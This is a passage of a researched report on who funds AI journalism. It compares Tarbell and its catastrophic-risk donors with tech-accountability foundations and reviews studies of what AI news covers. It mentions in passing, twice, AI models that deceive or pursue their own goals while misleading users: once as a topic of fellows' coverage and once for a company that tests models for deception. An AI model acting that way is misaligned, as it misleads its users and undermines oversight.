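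All of this could have happened without a conflict of interest. Short news stories about a new chief executive often quote only people from the organisation, and the reporter may not have known about the shares. The article also included the label "left-leaning", which a reporter trying to please the funder might have left out. One story can't show whether AP treats Omidyar more gently than other foundations. Comparing AP's stories about its funders with its stories about similar organisations that don't fund it would be more informative.

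The omission reveals a gap in the usual safeguards. A firewall keeps a donor out of editorial decisions, and a funding notice discloses the grant, but neither covers what the donor owns. Newsrooms could ask each foundation for a list of its investments in companies on the funded beat, and disclose those investments in any story that mentions the companies. Omidyar had already made its purchase public, so AP and the Guardian could have disclosed it in one sentence.

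## Comparison with donors who fund reporting on catastrophic risk

Donors who worry about an AI catastrophe also pay for journalism, mainly through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in San Francisco. Cillian Crosson founded the nonprofit in 2022, after taking part in a programme for charity founders. Tarbell pays reporters' salaries at established newsrooms, gives grants for single stories and whole news projects, and publishes Transformer, a newsletter about AI. Like the Pulitzer Center, it is an intermediary between donors and reporters.

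### Who pays for Tarbell

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists 17 grants worth $25,993,457 from 11 donors since 2022. Manifund is a website that collects and tracks donations to AI safety and other causes. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million, or 89 percent. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.1 million, including $807,000 in September 2026. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement, gave $593,000, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000.

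The list is not quite complete, since Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists other donors, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, but not how much they gave. Manifund also still counts $28,650 that six people donated through its site. Tarbell returned that money in September 2026 because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud in the collapse of FTX. The refund was about 0.1 percent of Tarbell's recorded income. Tarbell could not give up Coefficient's money as easily. It depends on one donor about as much as The Markup did at its launch, when Newmark had supplied 87 percent of its funding.

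Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, began its support in 2023 by announcing $575,000 for Training for Good, the nonprofit that ran the Tarbell fellowship at the time. It later raised the figure to $999,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, which copies entries from the funder's grants database. Some of this money paid for Training for Good's general costs. Two more grants followed, reported as $816,000 in November 2024 and $2,888,000 in August 2025. The three grants add up to $4.7 million, matching a Fox News total that 凤凰网 relayed in November 2026.

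Manifund's much higher total implies two further grants totaling about $18.4 million. They probably came after August 2025, because in September Tarbell was still trying to raise $6.4 million for 2026. If so, Coefficient gave nearly four times as much in roughly a year as it had in the previous two years.

Open Philanthropy listed the 2023 grant under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", so at least at first it saw the fellowship partly as a way to bring people into its own field.

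### Fellows, grants and Transformer

Tarbell Center fellows train full-time for three months, mostly online, and then work as reporters in a newsroom for nine. Past hosts include CBS News, Time, Bloomberg and the Guardian. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience. Omidyar Network pays its residents at a similar rate, equivalent to $96,000 a year. Tarbell's programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

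Tarbell tests and interviews applicants before newsrooms meet them, so editors can reject candidates but see only those Tarbell has approved. The Pulitzer Center, by contrast, requires applicants to have a letter from an outlet before they can apply.

Tarbell says it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". But it recruits partly on the effective altruism movement's online forum. In a post there, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, Tarbell said its ideal applicants were "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. A good reporter who considers talk of transformative AI to be marketing could still apply, but is less likely to see the post or feel invited by it.

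The training may matter as much as the selection. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center said newsrooms might fail to cover AI urgently enough, partly because journalists were sceptical about transformative AI. It said they were sceptical mainly because few had looked closely at the evidence. It wants every major newsroom to have a team of reporters who understand "societal-scale risks", and it hopes to support 10,000 stories by 2030. By its own count, 42 percent of full-time fellowship alumni had found journalism jobs at leading outlets by September 2025.

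Reporters can also apply to Tarbell for grants for particular stories, which were worth up to $20,000 each in mid-2026. Established writers can get longer residencies. Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at The Economist, became a Tarbell resident in 2024 and now edits Transformer.

In October 2026 Tarbell began to fund newsrooms directly. It plans to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The money can go to newsrooms, new media ventures and series about AI (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). A year earlier Tarbell had planned only a $500,000 pilot. The first grant was $480,000 for "Machine Gods", a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make with the American public radio network NPR (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). NPR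 will receive a separate $250,000.

Newton was already connected with Tarbell. Creative Writing News names him on the panel that judges Tarbell's story grants. There is no sign that this panel took part in the NPR decision, but Tarbell should say who made it.

Transformer has no close equivalent among the tech-accountability programmes, because its publisher also distributes the grants. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* lists as the newsletter's "core views" that society may be about to develop transformative AI and that such technology might pose risks to society as a whole. Transformer says it wants to publish a range of opinions within those limits. Coefficient provides most of its money but has no say over stories, and Transformer promises to disclose the relationship whenever it reports on a funder.

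Transformer also takes positions on current events. On 9 November 2026 its editor called for Jensen Huang to resign as head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang resigned three days later, and the board reappointed him on 23 November, according to 凤凰网. The dates alone don't show that the article had any effect.

### The programmes side by side

The table compares Tarbell with the two tech-accountability programmes that pay individual reporters. It leaves out pledges for AI work in general, such as Humanity AI's, because most of that money does not go to journalism.

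| | Tarbell Center | Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network | Omidyar Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to reporters in one year | Up to about $1.5 million (2025) | Up to $225,000 (2026 fellows) | $450,000 (2026 residents), plus the Tech Journalism Fund |
| Donors | Five on Manifund's list after refunds; one gave 89% | Seven main funders in May 2026 | One |
| Reporters supported | More than 50 by September 2025 | 44 fellows since 2022 | More than 33 residents since 2023 |
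| Where they work | Mostly in host newsrooms in the US, Britain and Hong Kong | For their own outlets, in at least 29 countries | Freelance, in the US |
| Stated purpose | Help society "navigate" increasingly advanced AI | Expand algorithmic accountability reporting | Support independent reporting on technology and people |
| Editorial terms | Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles | "Total editorial independence" | "No editorial discretion" for the funder |
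| Disclosure | Public list of donors; notices in at least some stories | Main funders listed; no crediting rule in the fellowship call | Credit required for Fund stories; no similar written rule for residents |

The figures for the Pulitzer and Omidyar payments are fairly reliable, since they are based on published rates and the number of reporters in the latest class. Tarbell's figure is an upper limit, based on the assumption that all 16 fellows of 2025 received the maximum of $70,000 then offered and that Tarbell gave out the $350,000 in story grants it had planned. The Tech Journalism Fund's yearly spending is unknown.

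The numbers of reporters come from the organisations themselves and do not measure the same thing. Tarbell's count includes people who received a story grant, which could be as little as $1,000, while a Pulitzer fellowship lasts ten months. The editorial terms are promises, and no outsider appears to have checked systematically whether the organisations keep them.

Tarbell is also better funded than its nearest counterpart, at least on the public record. The Pulitzer Center's AI grants from MacArthur and Humanity AI, plus $525,000 from the Ford Foundation to train 1,000 journalists, total about a thirteenth of what Tarbell has received. The real gap is smaller, because this total leaves out money from the network's other funders.

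Nobody has published a total for either group, so it isn't clear which spends more on journalism overall. The Markup's $23 million in launch money was nearly as much as Tarbell has raised in total, and tech-accountability foundations also fund the Guardian, AP and newsrooms that cover AI without a special grant. From these figures, catastrophic-risk money appears more concentrated. If Coefficient stopped funding journalism, most of Tarbell's programmes would be in trouble, whereas the Pulitzer Center could probably survive the loss of any one funder.

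Tarbell's spending on newsrooms may soon be much larger than the table shows. It would have to give out about $8 million a year to distribute $10 million between October 2026 and the end of 2027.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, had given money to Tarbell.

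In December 2025, Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, but had not disputed the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a notice about the connection to the story. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani.

Crosson replied that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" and that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit independent reporting instead of responding to its findings. Coefficient Giving said it played no part in coverage decisions. Staff at several host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervised the fellows, but they would not discuss the arrangement on the record.

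OpenAI had a good case for disclosure. The institute was a party to the dispute in the story, and it had helped fund the organisation that paid the reporter. Readers could reasonably want to know that, even if every fact in the story was correct. NBC could have told them from the start, because Tarbell publishes its donors' names.

The financial link was weak, however. The institute's $150,000 is less than 1 percent of Tarbell's recorded income. According to Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025), the money was for story grants, not fellowships. The institute did not directly pay this reporter's salary, although money for one programme can free up funds for another. OpenAI also did not publicly identify anything in the story that would have been different without the grant.

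The Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, objected more broadly that donors sceptical of AI were paying "to insert reporters in major newsrooms" who then amplified the donors' concerns. It pointed out that NBC had announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on a fellow whose salary it did not have to pay. Such funding does give donors influence, because a newsroom that is cutting staff has a strong reason to accept a free reporter, and that reporter covers AI.

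Tani had a similar worry, although he thought the fellows had produced some newsworthy scoops. He advised editors to "think twice" about taking journalists from an outside organisation that has a viewpoint on the subject they cover. Semafor, the news site where he works, had employed a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

OpenAI is also a large donor to journalism. Richard Tofel, who used to run ProPublica's business side, calls it the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), he puts its cash gifts to US newsrooms at $25 million over the last few years, about as much as Tarbell has received from all its donors. Those gifts don't make OpenAI's complaint about NBC wrong, but by the same standard, a newsroom that accepts OpenAI's money should disclose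 it in stories about the company.

### The same objection to tech-accountability foundations

Reporters funded by Omidyar Network can be in the same position as the NBC reporter. If Marty Swant, the 2026 resident who was to cover antitrust cases, wrote about one of the lawsuits against Google that Omidyar had backed, his funder would have an interest in the outcome. The link would be more direct than at NBC because Omidyar pays its residents itself, while the Future of Life Institute was a minor donor to the organisation that paid the NBC reporter.

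A milder version of the problem arises when a Pulitzer fellow quotes AI Now, because MacArthur and Humanity AI fund both organisations. Tarbell's fellows can also have sources who are donors. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs a company that tests AI models for deception, wrote on Manifund that several Tarbell journalists had interviewed him and asked critical, well-prepared questions. He then recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, part of the money it later returned.

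The objection that Tarbell's donors want to change the public debate also applies to both groups. The Ford Foundation's grant to train 1,000 journalists has the stated aim of "refocusing policymaking discourse on real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". Someone who fears human extinction from AI would probably read "hypothetical scenarios" as dismissing that fear. Tarbell hopes to make journalists take such scenarios more seriously. Both funders pay to change what reporters think is important, so calling only one of them ideological would be inconsistent.

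The two groups differ in how much the newsroom depends on the grant. Of the three programmes, only Tarbell's gives the host newsroom a full-time reporter at no cost. But a Tarbell fellow works under the newsroom's editors every day and takes their assignments, while an Omidyar resident develops stories alone and keeps in regular contact with the foundation's staff. It is hard to say which arrangement leaves more room for influence.

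Donors in both groups also have financial ties to Anthropic. 凤凰网 describes Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Coefficient's grants, as an early investor in the company, and Omidyar Network bought shares in 2024. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) used such links to question the independence of organisations that warn about AI. Transformer forbids its staff to own shares in individual companies they cover, but this rule can't remove a conflict that comes from its main donor's investments.

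Jasmine Sun, who wrote a New York Times essay on Anthropic's employees, had received money from both Omidyar and Tarbell. Crosson said that Tarbell had paid for her earlier article about data centres, which disclosed the grant, but not for the essay. That is a fair answer to the charge that Tarbell funded the essay, but it doesn't settle how long a reporter should go on disclosing past grants. Neither group appears to have a public rule about this. A year would be a sensible minimum for stories about a company in which the donor has invested.

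The usual promise of an editorial firewall does not distinguish the groups. Proof News, the newsroom Julia Angwin started after The Markup, lists Omidyar's Responsible Technology initiative among its supporters. In *Donors*, Proof News promises to keep decisions about coverage separate from all sources of revenue. Tarbell makes much the same promise, so readers have no obvious reason to trust one and distrust the other.

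### Shared reporters and subjects

Other journalists besides Sun have links to both groups. Sharon Weinberger, also one of Omidyar's 2026 residents, is a judge for Tarbell's story grants. Omidyar Network (2025) lists Garrison Lovely, who writes about catastrophic risk, among its former residents, alongside critics of the technology industry such as Brian Merchant.

Some newsrooms also have ties to both groups of funders. The Guardian has hosted a Tarbell fellow, Aisha Down, and runs the "Reworked" series, which Omidyar helps fund. The Seattle Times won money in 2018 from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative to report on automation and work, and is now a Tarbell partner newsroom.

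Tarbell's and Omidyar's calls for proposals are similar. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists six subjects that Tarbell wanted that June. Three closely match priorities of Omidyar's Tech Journalism Fund: the conduct of AI companies, AI policy, and AI's effects on work. Tarbell also asked for explanatory articles and for stories about China and about governments and militaries. A freelancer investigating how an AI company lobbies against regulation could send much the same proposal to both.

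The Tarbell Center's *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts* invites work on "current & future harms", and the Future of Life Institute described its grant in the same words. Of the eight pieces of journalism below, four were supported by tech-accountability foundations and four by donors who fund reporting on catastrophic risk.

| Subject | Supported by | Outlet | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|---|
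| Anduril's attempt to sell AI weapons to Britain | Tarbell | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico | Unclear |
| AI's use of energy | Tarbell | MIT Technology Review | Present-harm |
| How to evaluate the safety of AI models | Tarbell | Le Monde | Unclear |
| OpenAI's legal threats against critics | Tarbell | NBC News | Present-harm |
| Rotterdam's welfare algorithm | Pulitzer Center | WIRED and Lighthouse Reports | Present-harm |
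| AI-made sexual images of children on Instagram | Pulitzer Center | Núcleo | Present-harm |
| Match Group's dating apps | Pulitzer Center | The Markup | Present-harm |
| Employers' use of AI at work | Omidyar Network | The Guardian | Present-harm |

Tarbell and the Pulitzer Center chose most of these examples themselves to showcase their work, and the NBC story became known because of OpenAI's complaint, so the sample is not random. Even so, none of Tarbell's four examples clearly fits the catastrophic-risk framing.

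The Washington Examiner's review of articles by the 2025 fellows suggests the same, although it was meant to show the donors' influence. The newspaper found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, but the dangers it cited from the fellows' coverage were mostly present harms, including chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, deepfakes, bigotry in AI models, and data centres' energy use. Only one, AI models that pursue their own goals while misleading users, was close to loss of human control. The newspaper didn't give a count for each topic, so the proportions are unknown.

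The Examiner argued that many of these angles are popular with AI safety advocates anyway, and that negative headlines suit the donors better than positive ones. This may be partly right, since any story that makes AI companies look careless could strengthen the case for regulating them. But by that test, almost all critical reporting on AI would serve Tarbell's donors, including the investigations that Ford and MacArthur fund.

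The mixture more likely comes from how newsrooms work. A fellow at NBC or Time takes assignments from editors who need stories about recent events, and lawsuits and faulty products provide more of those than possible future catastrophes do. Donors have more control over the subject when they fund a publication with stated views, like Transformer, or a series with a fixed theme, like "Reworked".

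## What AI news covers and how much donors could have changed it

Researchers usually study what the news covers by collecting thousands of articles, sorting them into categories and counting them, a method called content analysis. Studies of AI news suggest that extinction was a minor subject until at least 2024, and that products, jobs, privacy and discrimination got far more space. These studies show how much coverage donors could have changed, but because none of them recorded who paid for the articles, they don't show whether donors changed any of it.

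### Coverage before ChatGPT

In the 2010s, the technology industry supplied many of the topics and sources for AI news. The 2018 British study that tied nearly 60 percent of articles to industry products, initiatives or announcements also found that a third of sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen describes similar research from Canada, which found few critical voices in the established media. A review of 30 studies found that most described AI coverage as largely positive and focused on economics.

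Nguyen and Hekman found more criticism in The New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. They collected 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 and searched them for words linked to four risks. At least one risk came up in about 55 percent of the articles. Bias and discrimination appeared in 30 percent, surveillance in 24 percent, cyber-crime or cyber-war in 20 percent, and false information in 9 percent. A word search also counts passing mentions, and the four risks did not include extinction, so these figures can't be used to compare the two framings.

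The four outlets became more critical over time. Articles about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. This shift began before most of the foundation money arrived. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative made its first journalism grants in 2018, and The Markup began publishing in 2020. However, foundations were already supporting ProPublica and research on algorithmic accountability, so the early criticism wasn't entirely independent of them.

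A few reporters wrote a large part of the coverage. Cade Metz alone wrote close to 200 articles for Wired and The New York Times, about a sixth of the two outlets' total. A donor who pays for one busy reporter could therefore noticeably change what a newsroom publishes about AI.

### Harms in the news from 2022 to 2024

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the broadest count in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used 41 search terms to find English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. After removing corporate blogs and outlets without a usable rating of political leaning, they managed to download 42,853 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out the articles that described effects of AI, summarised each negative effect in a sentence and sorted the sentences into categories. It found negative effects in 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

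The researchers calculated each category's share of those 16,312 articles. The last column below gives its share of all 42,853, to show how common each subject was in AI news as a whole. An article can count in several categories.

| Category | Share of articles with a negative effect | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% | 19.3% |
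| Legal and rights risks | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| – Privacy | 13.6% | 5.2% |
| – Discrimination and bias | 13.0% | 4.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety risks, such as sexual images and hate speech | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% | 0.7% |

These categories only partly match the two framings. Societal risks include job losses that AI might cause in future, and content safety includes chatbots that help someone build a biological weapon. The fairest comparison is probably between two narrow subjects, discrimination and existential risk. Discrimination appeared in nearly twice as many articles as existential risk.

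GPT-4o did not sort the sentences very reliably. Two of the researchers had sorted 1,060 of them by hand, and they compared its choices with their own using a standard measure, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the sentences GPT-4o put in a category that the researchers had put there too. Recall is the share of the sentences the researchers put in a category that GPT-4o put there too. A perfect score is 1, and GPT-4o averaged only 0.60 across 13 categories.

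That average makes the main results look worse than they are. One of the 13 categories was for sentences that described no real harm, and GPT-4o recognised only 5 percent of them. The researchers kept the six categories with a recall of at least 0.7, and these averaged 0.77. Existential risk scored 0.84, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.95. Correcting for both kinds of error would lower its share of articles from 7.2 percent to just under 6 percent. The high score is a little surprising, because the published instructions to GPT-4o mistakenly define existential threats as unequal access to AI, so the model apparently relied on the category's name instead.

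Concentrated power scored 0.33, and the researchers dropped the category. This leaves a gap in the evidence on tech-accountability foundations, since corporate power is one of their main concerns. GPT-4o found only 27 percent of the sentences the researchers put in this category, so its count, 1 percent of all the harms, is probably too low.

The sample also contains nothing from Latin America, and 43 percent of its articles came from the United States. The researchers could not download most articles, often because of a paywall, so some newspapers with large investigative teams may be missing. The search terms did not include "algorithm," so the study would have missed the many accountability stories that describe something like a city's "welfare algorithm" without mentioning AI or machine learning.

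A second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), analysed 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used seven categories from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology repository that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, scoring 0.90 on 300 hand-sorted sentences. But both studies cover the same period and draw on the same news database, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

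It also has no separate category for existential risk. It groups extinction with ordinary technical faults under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category appeared in 20 percent of the American articles, but this is a poor measure of how often they discussed extinction.

The study is more useful on politics. The researchers used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to compare American outlets.

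| Category | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets reported on discrimination more, but they often meant something different by it. Their examples included AI models that favoured the left and Google's Gemini depicting America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that disadvantaged applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition error. A count of "discrimination" stories therefore includes many that the Ford Foundation would be unlikely to fund. The figures for right-leaning outlets are less certain because they come from only about 460 articles.

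On safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about weak safeguards in chatbots, while right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and loss of control. This fits the 27-country study, in which existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning outlets.

### Newer studies and the surge of September 2026

Studies published in 2026 still use articles from 2024 and earlier. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, analysed 1,662 English and Spanish articles published up to July 2024. They identified six broad narratives, including surveillance, technology as business, and AI against humans. The last of these included extinction, which was often raised by the leaders of technology companies. The researchers took at most 100 articles from each outlet, so their sample is better evidence of which stories were circulating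 than of how common each was.

In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) measured the language of 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. The articles' tone became slightly more negative, but their language about the future became more positive. A newsroom can evidently become more critical of today's AI without becoming more pessimistic about its future.

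No published content analysis appears to cover 2025 or 2026, and the balance of coverage may have changed a lot since 2024. On 9 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. His post had more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). When Jan Leike left OpenAI with a similar warning in May 2024, his post drew 6.1 million views.

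Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention had surged, and that it grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Their article appeared in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on this risk and has an interest in seeing attention rise. But the technology writer Karl Bode (2026), a critic of the coverage, agrees that there was a lot of it. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, he complained that the press had spent weeks telling the public that software was about to kill everyone.

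The views and complaints do not show how many articles newsrooms published. Existential risk almost certainly took up a larger share of the news that month than the 7.2 percent found in the earlier study, but nobody seems to have published a figure. The surge also produced stories about present harms. Five days after Coxon's post, The Intercept published Lennard (2026), *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, which drew attention to data centres and AI in war.

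### Why these shares do not reveal donors' influence

The figures for 2022 to 2024 show more AI coverage of discrimination than of extinction. Funding from foundations that wanted this could explain the pattern, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that layoffs, wrongful arrests and copyright cases give reporters a steady supply of stories, whereas a story about extinction usually needs an occasion such as an open letter or a resignation. Coverage of extinction would then be low most of the time, with sudden peaks much like the rise in September 2026.

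Industry publicity also influences AI coverage. Companies constantly announce products, which helps explain why so many AI articles describe no harm. Companies can also publicise AI's dangers. Bode blames the technology industry for September's doomsday coverage, although Coxon was leaving the industry and criticising it. Allaham and colleagues suggest that industry influence may be one reason coverage looks so similar around the world.

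Readers' interests also affect coverage. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, explained the reaction to Coxon's post partly by saying that "fear sells". Fear can't be the whole explanation, because extinction is as frightening as any subject and was still rare in the news until 2024. But many readers also fear for their jobs, and economic risks appeared in a quarter of the articles that mentioned negative effects of AI.

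Finally, editors usually prefer stories with a named victim, a document and someone to hold responsible. A story about an algorithm that wrongly cuts off a family's benefits offers all three, while warnings about future AI seldom do. Even without foundation money, an editor would probably still choose the benefits story more often.

Comparing countries is a weak test of whether the grants changed coverage. Much of the foundation money described so far went to American reporters and newsrooms, so if it strongly increased coverage of discrimination, American articles might be expected to cover the subject more often than articles elsewhere. In the six-country study, discrimination and toxicity appeared in 20.2 percent of American articles, compared with 25.9 percent in Israel, 24.2 percent in South Africa and 21.2 percent in Britain. This counts against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out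 a smaller one. The American share might have been even lower without the grants. The Pulitzer Center also funds reporters in many countries, and foreign outlets copy American stories, both of which could raise the shares elsewhere.

### A rough estimate of the number of funded stories

The simplest limit on donors' direct influence is the number of stories they pay for. Allaham and colleagues found 1,218,058 AI articles over 34 months, or about 430,000 a year. The 235,636 from national news outlets, or about 83,000 a year, are a better comparison because the full count includes corporate and technical blogs.

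The number of funded stories is much less certain. The table gives low and high guesses for one year, based on the most recent programmes. Only the low figure for Omidyar Network's residents uses a published expectation, which is that each resident will produce about one piece a month.

| Funded work | Assumed output | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omidyar Network's residents | One or two pieces a month each, for six months | 54 | 108 |
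| Pulitzer Center's AI fellows | One to five stories each | 9 | 45 |
| Tech Journalism Fund | Number of grants unknown | 10 | 50 |
| The Markup, within CalMatters | One to four stories a week | 50 | 200 |
| Funded AI coverage at the Guardian and AP | One to ten stories a week | 50 | 500 |
| **Tech-accountability foundations, total** | | **173** | **903** |
| Tarbell's fellows | Two a month to two a week each, for nine months | 312 | 1,248 |
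| Tarbell's story grants and Transformer | One to four stories a week | 50 | 200 |
| **Tarbell, total** | | **362** | **1,448** |

On these assumptions, tech-accountability foundations pay for 0.2 to 1.1 percent of AI stories in national outlets, and Tarbell's donors pay for 0.4 to 1.7 percent. Even if Tarbell published 2,500 stories a year to reach its goal of 10,000, its share would be about 3 percent.

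The true figures could be outside these ranges. AI news has probably grown since 2024, which would make the shares smaller. Counting every AI story from newsrooms with general foundation support, such as ProPublica, would make them larger. The count also gives a year-long investigation the same weight as a three-paragraph news item.

Donors could still supply a noticeable part of the coverage of a narrow subject. If the shares in the 27-country study apply to all national outlets, those outlets publish about 4,100 stories a year that mention discrimination by AI and 2,300 that mention existential risk. If all the stories that tech-accountability foundations pay for were about discrimination, they would make up 4 to 22 percent of the stories that mention it. If all of Tarbell's were about existential risk, they would make up 16 to 63 percent of the stories that mention that subject. The real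 shares must be far lower, because the foundations also pay for stories about labour and antitrust, and Tarbell's fellows write mostly about other subjects.

### How a few investigations can have a larger effect

Most news stories have little effect on later coverage, but a few lead to hundreds more. More than 160 outlets carried The Markup's mortgage investigation, which is almost as many stories as the low estimate for a year of funded work. Three investigations with that reach would add around 480 stories, equal to more than a tenth of a year's coverage of discrimination by AI. Few investigations spread so widely, and some of the 160 outlets may not be national.

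Stories also keep circulating after the first week. The Markup published its findings in August 2021, before the period that Allaham and colleagues studied, yet their examples from left-leaning outlets include biased mortgage algorithms. Those articles may well have drawn on The Markup's work, but a content analysis would count them as ordinary news and would not show the grants behind the original.

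Researchers and auditors use investigations too. Many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, come from newspaper articles. Allaham and colleagues took nine of the 40 search terms for their six-country study from articles in that database. Past investigations thus helped determine which articles the study counted as AI news, and may have tilted the sample towards stories about failures.

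The two studies also cite "Machine Bias" and WIRED's Rotterdam investigation as proof that journalists can expose faulty systems. They wrongly describe the Rotterdam story as covering the Dutch child-benefit scandal, a separate case. Widely cited investigations can shape what experts believe even when the experts get the details wrong.

Official action leads to more news stories. When the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cited The Markup's mortgage finding in a speech, he overstated it. Reporters could cover the speech without reading the original analysis and repeat his error, so a finding's wide influence isn't evidence that it was reported accurately.

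The same process works for any subject and any donor, and Coxon's post showed that it also works without donors. Copying means that foundation money could influence far more stories than it funds, but it also makes that influence harder to measure, because most of the additional coverage appears in newsrooms that received no grant.

### How to isolate the effect of a grant

A convincing study would compare newsrooms that received a grant with similar ones that did not, before and after the money arrived. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Let F₁ and F₂ be the share of a funded newsroom's AI stories that deal with, say, discrimination before and after the grant, and let U₁ and U₂ be the same shares in unfunded newsrooms. The estimated effect is:

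(F₂ − F₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

Suppose the share rises from 13 to 20 percent in the funded newsroom and from 13 to 17 percent in the others. Events or fashions that affected all the newsrooms probably explain 4 of the funded newsroom's 7 points of growth, so the grant's estimated effect would be the other 3 points.

This works only if the newsrooms would have changed at the same rate without the grant. Researchers could check whether their coverage had moved in parallel for several years beforehand. Even if it had, a newsroom might seek a grant because it has already decided to expand its AI coverage. AP, for example, sets its priorities before looking for donors. As with the Pulitzer Center's fellows, the best comparison group would be applicants that narrowly missed the grant. For a stronger comparison, a donor with more good applicants than money could choose among the finalists by lottery.

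Paluch's study is a partial model for studying how grants affect coverage. He published his hypotheses and methods before running the main analysis, which made it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. He compared articles from the month before and the month after the releases of GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Overall tone changed reliably only after GPT-3's release, when it became more negative. But every outlet experienced each release at the same time, so he had no unaffected group for comparison. Grants are easier to study because they reach only some newsrooms. A study of grants would need to follow coverage for a year or more, because an investigation can take that long to appear.

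The study would also need many newsrooms. If each publishes 300 AI stories a year and 13 percent concern discrimination, chance could easily move the result for a single pair of newsrooms by several percentage points. With one pair, the study could reliably detect only an effect of about 11 points or more. With 20 pairs, it could detect an effect of about 2.5 points, though the effect would have to be somewhat larger if the newsrooms' coverage also diverged for other reasons.

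Researchers should count stories as well as shares, and separate the stories that the grant paid for from the rest. If a newsroom adds 30 funded stories on labour and publishes 30 fewer on other AI subjects, the donor has changed what the newsroom covers without increasing its total number of AI stories. The people who sort the articles should not know which newsrooms had grants. Researchers could also check for copying by searching the unfunded newsrooms' articles for passages, findings and names from the funded investigations. Otherwise a very successful investigation might appear to have no effect because the unfunded newsrooms covered it too.

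The same design would suit both groups of donors. Researchers could compare how the Guardian's coverage changed after "Reworked" began with how coverage changed at newspapers that had no such grant, and compare newsrooms that hosted a Tarbell fellow with finalists that did not. They could also test whether newsrooms with fellows responded differently to the surge of September 2026, since all of these newsrooms faced the same event. They would need exact grant dates, lists of the funded stories and the names of unsuccessful applicants, most of which only the donors and their intermediaries have.

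## The dispute over whether one framing crowds out the other

Critics of the catastrophic-risk framing often say that talk of human extinction draws attention, money and legislation away from people whom AI is already harming. Philosophers call this the distraction argument. If the critics are right, donors who pay for reporting on catastrophe may be weakening reporting on discrimination and surveillance. Conversely, stories about present harms could leave readers unprepared for something worse.

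### The distraction argument in 2023

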